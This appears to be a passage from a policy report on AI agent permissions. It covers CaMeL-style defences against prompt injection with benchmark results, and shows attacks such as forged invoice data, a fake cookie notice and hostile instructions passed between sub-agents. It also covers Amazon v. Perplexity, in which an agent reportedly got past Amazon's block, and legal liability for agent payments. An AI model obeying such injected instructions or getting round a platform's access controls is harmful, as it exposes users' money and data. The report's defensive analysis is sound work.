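Users of Meta's own agent, Muse, can connect a mailbox and give it standing permission to send mail. The agent then has all three properties and might not ask before sending each message. This satisfies the rule only if Sentinel counts as a reliable check. NebuSec's attack extracted private conversations without prompting the user, which suggests that Sentinel was not reliable enough in November. OpenClaw's default settings break the rule outright once the user connects a mailbox.

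### How CaMeL would pay the invoice

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the most ambitious of these designs. It assumes that hostile text will mislead any model that reads it, so it prevents that model from choosing what the agent does. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts, which would handle the invoice as follows.

A privileged model sees the user's request and a list of tools, but none of the user's mail. Suppose the user has asked it to pay the plumber's latest invoice if it is under $300. It writes a short program:

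```
email = find_latest_email(sender="ana@plumber.example")
bill = extract(email, ["amount", "account"])
if bill.amount < 300:
    send_money(to=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model. For the second line, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an amount and an account number.

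The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may see it. It checks these labels against a security policy before allowing or refusing a payment.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the quarantined model may treat it as genuine, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no forwarding step. The attack therefore fails however it is worded, which no filter or training method can guarantee.

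The attacker can still try to change the values. A hidden line in the email might make the quarantined model return a different account number, and the program would then pay the wrong person. To prevent this, one policy rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. The rule would stop this attack, but it would also block the real payment, because both values come from the email in either case.

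A more workable policy would take the account number from the user's earlier payments to the plumber and use the email only for the amount, up to the $300 limit. If the email gave a different account number, the system would prompt the user, who could phone the plumber to check. This would catch the common fraud in which someone hijacks a tradesman's mailbox and sends bills with new bank details. It can't help with the first payment to a new plumber, or with a bill from the real plumber for work that was never done. CaMeL permits invoices as input but cannot check whether they are accurate.

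### What CaMeL costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in early tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and completed about as many tasks as before. Louck and colleagues put the drop in completed tasks at several percentage points.

A harder test in July 2026 produced less favourable results. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports testing several defences on GPT-5.2 with 96 AgentDojo tasks and 108 new attacks, which used forged data instead of hidden instructions.

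| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Random labels on data fields, so that forged ones stand out | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by written rules | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 36.5% | 0% |

Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent finished only about 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 without a defence. In this mode, the interpreter also tracks indirect influence. For example, the program above pays only if the amount is under $300, so the email affects whether the payment happens. Very few useful tasks are free of such influence.

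CaMeL's milder settings did much worse. Forged-data attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time without any policies and 23.1% of the time with policies but no tracking of indirect influence. The researchers attribute the second figure partly to a bug that removed the labels from values the quarantined model had extracted. A corrected version might offer a better trade-off than either extreme.

In the same test, ordinary hidden instructions worked on the undefended GPT-5.2 only 0.2% of the time, so CaMeL looks less necessary against simple attacks. But those instructions came from a fixed list, and attackers who adapt succeed much more often. CaMeL's protection against new instructions doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

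### Successors from 2026

CaMeL works best when each tool has a clear purpose, such as `send_money`. Many personal agents instead act by clicking through websites. It is hard to write a useful policy for clicks, because a click might open a menu or transfer money depending on what is on the screen.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design by having the planner write out in advance what to do in every eventuality, without seeing the screen. The plan might include what to do if the bank shows a cookie notice or has already signed the user out. These plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five in AgentDojo. The best models kept up to 57% of their usual performance, which is impressive under that constraint, but the lost performance would frustrate most customers.

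An attacker still couldn't add steps, but could influence which planned steps the agent took. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker chose. If the plumber's bill linked to a payment page, a fake button there could also send the agent to an attacker's site.

Another weakness appears when agents work together, as Muse's helper agents do. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database that contained a hostile instruction. The main agent handled the result as untrusted data but pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

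The same thing could happen with the invoice if a mail helper summarised the bill and a payment helper treated the summary as an instruction. The researchers' fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, but an attacker who knows about the gap would target it. The fix also made the agents less useful, though only slightly for the strongest models.

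Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any of it runs. A user or bank could require the agent to look up the saved account before every payment. If the privileged model wrote a program that skipped this step, the checker would find the path that breaks the rule and send the program back for repair before the agent opened the email or paid anyone. The checker sometimes rejects a safe program because it simplifies loops. It also leaves rules that depend on actual values, such as the amount on the bill, to CaMeL.

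No consumer agent is known to use CaMeL or any of these successors, probably mainly because they make agents less useful and would require writing policies for thousands of services. It would be easier to start with a few actions, such as payments to saved accounts, where the tools are well defined and a mistake is expensive.

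## What rules on agent permissions would need to cover

A user may be willing to let an agent into an online account when the company that runs the account is not. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court since November 2025 over whose permission counts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser handles all communication with Amazon.

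Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, formally demanded on 31 October that the company stop, and sued a few days later.

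Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US anti-hacking law. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, a company has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. As evidence of loss, Amazon pointed to the hours its staff had spent building tools to block Comet. It made a similar claim under California's computer crime law.

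In its October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for protecting them. Amazon also said that an agent that hides its identity interferes with its efforts to manage security risks. Perplexity answered that login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

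Perplexity's answer covers passwords but not screenshots, which could show a customer's address or past orders. Amazon has a good reason to want agents to identify themselves, because a shop that knows an agent is placing an order can watch for signs that someone has misled the agent. But Amazon also sells through its own shopping assistants, and labeling agents makes it easy to block competitors' agents.

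Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, though she considered it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court had held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. The appeals court put the injunction on hold before it took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

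On 4 August, the panel threw out the injunction, holding that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without permission. The judges took that word to mean a person, and they called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. The California claim failed for the same reason. The panel did not adopt a suggestion that one of its members, Judge Eric Tung, had made at the June hearing. According to a news report reposted by Stockopedia, he said the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

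The judges also worried that Amazon's broad reading of the CFAA could make criminals of people who use an AI browser to shop, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a ground for lawsuits. EFF, a digital rights group whose brief the court drew on for its account of the technology, thinks the ruling is legally and technically correct.

The ruling is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for harm its assistant causes. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. That would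 be undesirable, since many of those users have probably never read Amazon's terms.

The full appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies less on hacking law and more on contract law. The courts have therefore not yet decided whether a customer may let an agent into an account against the platform's wishes.

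Amazon had also begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Muse does store them, but Meta's design prevents the agent from accessing them.

The August ruling may not help Meta much. Muse works from Meta's cloud and a dot's browser runs in OpenAI's, so the provider's computers contact the shop directly, which Comet's servers never did. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to run agents on users' own computers, which is awkward for security because OpenClaw's users have exposed many of their files and passwords that way.

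### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the US standards agency, has done more work than most official bodies on how agents should get access. This work doesn't bind private companies, but it may affect them indirectly because government buyers and regulators often borrow from NIST's standards, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out.

NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative early in 2026 and asked the public how to secure agents. In February it also published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which begins with questions for reviewers. These include how an agent can have least privilege if nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how it can prove that it has authority for a particular action, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

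Booth and colleagues propose a project to test existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, on these problems. They want systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, record what it does, and track where its data came from. The project would produce a practical guide with working examples.

But the project is for businesses. Booth and colleagues say that later rounds could cover individuals' agents, and that the first won't deal with outside agents from untrusted sources. The first round therefore leaves out people running OpenClaw at home, as well as Amazon's problem of how to treat another company's agent that uses a customer's login.

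In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. These could help a mail provider or a company like Meta, but they are aimed at organisations rather than individuals. NIST staff have also written two blog posts about agent identity, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The most recent official document about agents that exceed their authority is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for what US agencies now call "super intelligence" agents, including telling affected parties, the government and the public about incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

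Its definition of an incident leaves out most attacks on personal agents because the agent's action has to be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition would cover an agent that breaks out of its sandbox unprompted, but not one that forwards a password-reset email because a stranger told it to in a message, even if the forwarded email does the user more harm.

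### Data protection law and other people's mail

European law goes further than NIST's guidance because it is binding and protects people who have never used the agent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone whose personal data an organisation handles. The UK has kept a very similar law since leaving the EU.

Suppose Maria emails a friend, Tom, about her cancer diagnosis, and Tom has connected his mailbox to a personal agent. The agent reads the message, sends its text to a language model and perhaps saves a note about it in memory. Maria hasn't agreed to any of this and probably doesn't know about it.

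The GDPR doesn't apply to what Tom does for purely personal or household purposes, so he doesn't need Maria's permission to use an agent, just as he wouldn't need it to show the email to his wife. This exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the agent, which needs a lawful basis for handling Maria's data, has to keep it secure, and should use no more of it than the task requires. Health data has extra protection, and companies usually meet the added requirements by getting the explicit consent of the person concerned, in this case Maria.

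Email providers have always stored messages like Maria's, but an agent can also combine her message with others, save a summary and send it somewhere. If the company also uses the message to train its models, it is acting for its own purposes and will find it much harder to argue that it is only helping Tom. OpenAI and Meta let users like Tom opt out of training, but Maria has no setting to change.

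A company that gets Maria's data from somebody else normally has to tell her, and she has the right to ask for a copy or to object to its use. But the company can often avoid telling her if that would take disproportionate effort, and it may not be able to tell which Maria the email is about. If she never hears about the agent, she can't use her other rights.

Tom could lose his exemption if the agent published what it read. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, the EU's highest court held that posting people's details on a public website is not a household activity. An agent that mentioned Maria's illness on Moltbook would create the same problem for its owner, who may not have seen the post. An employer that connects an agent to a work mailbox never has the exemption.

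The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. If Maria and Tom live there, Maria mostly has to rely on state law, or on the Federal Trade Commission to act against a company that breaks its promises.

Regulators have started to explain how these duties apply to agents. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office stressed that organisations remain responsible for the data their agents handle. The report set out the office's early thinking and is not formal guidance. In February, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use OpenClaw on systems holding sensitive or confidential data. The warning was not an order, but the GDPR, on which it was based, is binding, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

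### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is also binding, but it was not designed around permissions. Its strictest requirements, including automatic logging, human oversight and protection against attacks, apply to a list of high-risk uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Sorting mail and booking restaurants are not on the list. The Act's duties for those who deploy AI also do not apply to people who use it for personal, non-professional purposes.

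One provision could affect ordinary personal agents. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that haggles with a car dealer by email should therefore probably disclose that it is AI. The provision doesn't cover Maria, because the agent reads her message without talking to her. It doesn't settle Amazon's complaint either, because there the agent interacts with a website rather than a person.

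Developers of the most powerful models must also assess major risks and report serious incidents. These duties cover the model, but most of the failures in OpenClaw and Muse came from the software around it. A company could meet all of these duties and still offer a mailbox permission that never expires.

### Chinese warnings about OpenClaw

Chinese authorities responded quickly to OpenClaw. In February 2026, a security platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured installations were open to attack and data leaks. In March, the national computer emergency response team warned about prompt injection, malicious skills and accidental data deletion. Around the same time, authorities told state agencies and state-run banks not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

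The public warnings were advice, while the instructions to state bodies presumably bound their staff but not people at home. Shenzhen's Longgang district was also proposing subsidies for people who built on the software, so the government was not simply hostile to it.

The Chinese approach restricts where an agent may run, which is easy to check. A bank can look for OpenClaw on its computers much more easily than it can judge whether each agent's permissions are suitably narrow. The approach does little to protect people who are still free to use an agent. China's Personal Information Protection Law is binding and covers companies that handle personal data, but it has a household exemption much like Europe's.

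### What the rules would have to settle

The table lists the main questions that rules on agent permissions would have to answer. It covers mostly US and EU law.

| Question | Incident that shows the need | Main rule now | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may grant access? | Amazon blocked Comet and Muse although its customers had authorised them | Hacking law and the platform's terms | No clear rule on when a platform may refuse a customer's agent |
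| How much access, and for how long? | OpenClaw deleted mail when its owner wanted only suggestions | The GDPR's limits on unnecessary use of data | Mail providers don't have to offer narrow or expiring permissions |
| What about other people's data? | An agent called Ash gave a stranger 124 email records | The GDPR | Home users are exempt, and the senders rarely find out |
| Who answers for add-ons and sub-agents? | Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub | Criminal law, and from December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | No general duty to vet skills, and weak coverage of free software |
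| What may agents share with each other? | Agents on Moltbook sent each other API keys | The GDPR's security duties on the site | No specific limit on what an agent may pass on |
| What may the provider see? | Meta acknowledged that it could look inside users' Muse machines | The GDPR and the company's own promises | No clear duty to make such access technically impossible |
| What records must exist? | Companies could not see which accounts employees' Muse agents could reach | The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems | Most personal agents are not high-risk |
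| How does access end? | A dot's session cookies remain after the user disconnects 1Password | The GDPR's right to withdraw consent | No single way to cancel access at every connected service |
| Who must hear about a breach? | Meta did not comment publicly on NebuSec's attack | The GDPR and US state breach laws | A serious flaw may not count if nobody is known to have used it |
| Who pays for a mistake? | Google's sample payment agents bought the wrong product in tests | Payment law | Unclear whether the user authorised the payment |

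Ending an agent's access would probably be the easiest of these to improve. A user may now have to remove the agent from their Google account, clear its cookies for a shop, delete an API key at an accounting service and ask the provider to erase its copies of their data. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but this applies to consent to the use of data, and withdrawing it doesn't cancel a key at another company.

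A better rule would require the agent's provider to keep a list of every credential it holds and to cancel or delete them all on request. Large online services would have to accept those cancellations. The agent should also stop any task in progress, because Trail of Bits found that an OpenClaw task could continue with permissions the user had withdrawn. These steps would still not recover data that the agent had already sent elsewhere.

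Rules on record-keeping are harder to write, because a full log of what an agent has read would be a second copy of the user's private data. For most disputes, it should be enough to record which action the agent took, which permission it used, who received the result and whether anybody approved the action. Investigators might sometimes also need the hostile message that manipulated the agent. The provider could keep a copy for a short time, since attackers may tell the agent to delete the original.

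Rules need to limit the access that add-ons and sub-agents inherit. A helper agent that summarises mail, for instance, doesn't need permission to send it. A rule could require each add-on and sub-agent to start with no access and receive only what the user or the main agent gives it. Somebody also has to be responsible for checking popular skills. ClawHub is the obvious candidate, but it serves a free project with no budget even for security reports.

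Under the GDPR, a company has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. These duties apply only when there is a breach, so if Meta concluded that nobody had used the flaws that NebuSec found, it might owe its users no notice. This is normal for software, and a notice for every bug would be useless. But a flaw that exposes a user's whole credential store is a good candidate for an exception, because the user could replace the credentials in case the company is wrong that nobody used the flaw.

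US state laws often cover only certain kinds of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number or account details. An agent's memory file might describe a user's marriage and debts without containing any of the information these laws cover.

### Liability for one unwanted payment

Suppose a user gives an agent their bank login so it can pay bills. An instruction hidden in an email misleads the agent into transferring $600 to a stranger. The user notices the next day and calls the bank.

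In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The user plainly got no benefit. The dispute would be about who initiated the transfer, and there are at least three possible answers:

- **The user did.** If the agent is merely a tool, its payment may count as the user's own. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way about access to Amazon, though it limited its ruling to hacking law. The user would lose the whole $600.
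- **The agent's provider did.** A company counts as a person, so this fits the definition better. But Regulation E excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even to a relative or colleague who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The user would lose $600 again.
- **The attacker did.** The attacker had no authority, and the user never gave them a login. The transfer would be unauthorised, and the bank would have to refund most or all of it.

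The third answer seems the fairest, since the attacker caused the payment and received the money. It also has some support in the official commentary, under which a transfer is unauthorised if a criminal got the means of access from the consumer by fraud. But this attacker never had the login and only got the agent to use it. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorised, which helps the user, but its records will show a valid login and nothing unusual.

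If the transfer was unauthorised, the user's share of the loss should be no more than $50. Regulation E has higher limits for people who report late, but these apply to further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. Carelessness doesn't raise the user's share. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or longer if it credits the money back in the meantime.

Paying by credit card would not remove the uncertainty. The user's liability for unauthorised use is also usually limited to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The bank could argue that an agent with the user's card details had apparent authority, even if the user had never allowed the purchase.

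The European counterpart is the second Payment Services Directive, which treats a payment as authorised if the user consented to it. Banks normally have to check online payments with two separate proofs of identity and link the check to the exact amount and recipient. If the user's phone showed "€600 to J. Smith" and the user tapped "approve", the payment was probably authorised, however the agent came to request it. This check is better than a general approval prompt because it comes from the bank and the agent can't reword it, but the user still has to read it.

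Banks may skip the check in some cases, such as payments under €30 or to recipients the user has marked as trusted. If the agent's payment went through without the check and the user had not consented, the bank must refund the full amount unless the user acted fraudulently. For other unauthorised payments, the user may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving an agent the password and security codes was gross negligence.

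| How a court treats the payment | User's loss on $600 in the US | User's loss on €600 in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The user authorised it | $600 | €600 |
| Nobody with authority made it | Up to $50 | Up to €50, or nothing if the bank skipped the two-part check |
| Nobody with authority made it, but the user was grossly negligent | Up to $50 | Up to €600 |

The same mistake can cost the user nothing or the whole amount, depending mostly on definitions that lawmakers wrote before such agents existed.

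The user could also try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but would have to prove negligence or breach of contract, and the provider's terms may exclude most claims. In the EU, a company that initiates payments from customers' accounts at other banks generally needs a licence and must compensate the bank for unauthorised payments that are the company's fault. A hosted agent that pays bills from a bank account looks very much like such a service, though regulators would have to decide whether it is one.

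The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers destroyed personal data but not purely financial losses, so it would not help with this payment. A European whose commercial agent wiped their family photos might have a claim, but the owner of an OpenClaw agent that did the same probably would not, because the directive excludes free software developed outside a business.

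Lawmakers could treat a payment as unauthorised whenever an outsider caused it by deceiving the agent. The bank would refund the user and could then claim against the agent's provider if the provider's checks had failed. This would put the cost on companies that can help prevent such payments. But some users would falsely blame hidden instructions for purchases they regretted, so the rule would work only with reliable records of what the agent had read. Banks might also ban agents altogether. The rule also would not cover an agent that pays the wrong person through its own mistake.

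### Are new rules a good idea?

Critics of new rules can argue that existing law is sufficient. Courts have applied contract, negligence and fraud law to new technology many times. Nearly every US state has had a law since around 2000 that recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no human reviewed them. The Ninth Circuit decided Amazon's appeal under a statute from 1986.

This argument is fairly strong for theft, broken promises and careless security, but weaker for the questions in the table that depend on who counts as the actor. Judge John Hinderaker, who sat on the Ninth Circuit panel, said at the hearing that the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI. The courts have spent a year on Amazon's case without settling whether the customer's permission is enough. A user who lost $600 can't afford to litigate the meaning of "initiated" for that long.

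Early rules could also lock in bad designs. If lawmakers had acted in 2025, they might well have required a human to approve every significant action. In Anthropic's later test, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Such a law would have kept companies asking for approvals that protect almost nobody, and might have discouraged work on automatic reviewers. Requiring the strictest version of CaMeL, on the other hand, would have made agents safe but nearly useless.

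Rules on agents should require results and leave the method open. A law can require that users be able to cut off an agent's access everywhere, that providers report certain failures and that someone other than the victim pays for fraud, all without specifying a token format. Companies would then have a reason to find out which safeguards work. Limits on permissions are harder to define by result, because "no more access than the task needs" means little until someone decides how to measure it. For these limits, NIST's slower approach of testing existing standards first makes sense, though it should include consumers' agents sooner.

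The most serious objection to requiring narrow permissions is that they could help dominant companies. Only Google can create a narrower permission for Gmail, and only Amazon can for Amazon accounts. If the law required agents to use official permissions, a platform could refuse to offer them, charge for them, or give its own assistant better ones. Perplexity's complaint about Amazon illustrates how this might happen.

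European banking rules offer a way around this. Banks in the EU must let licensed payment services act on a customer's account if the customer agrees, and cannot require the service to sign a contract with them. The service has to identify itself each time. The bank can refuse access only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use. If the same rules applied to shopping, Amazon would know which orders came from agents and could not shut out Perplexity just for being a competitor.

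This requirement would make more sense for the largest platforms, where customers have few alternatives and the owner runs its own agent, than for every website. Applying it everywhere would be excessive, because a small shop shouldn't have to build a separate interface for agents and some sites have good reasons to allow only human users.

Licensing also favors large companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which can pay for lawyers, audits and insurance that a volunteer project like OpenClaw can't. One solution would be to require licenses only for companies that hold many people's credentials, and let individuals run their own agents without a license, using tokens with low spending limits and short lifetimes. An attacker who misled one of those agents could still take its owner's money, but only up to the spending limit.
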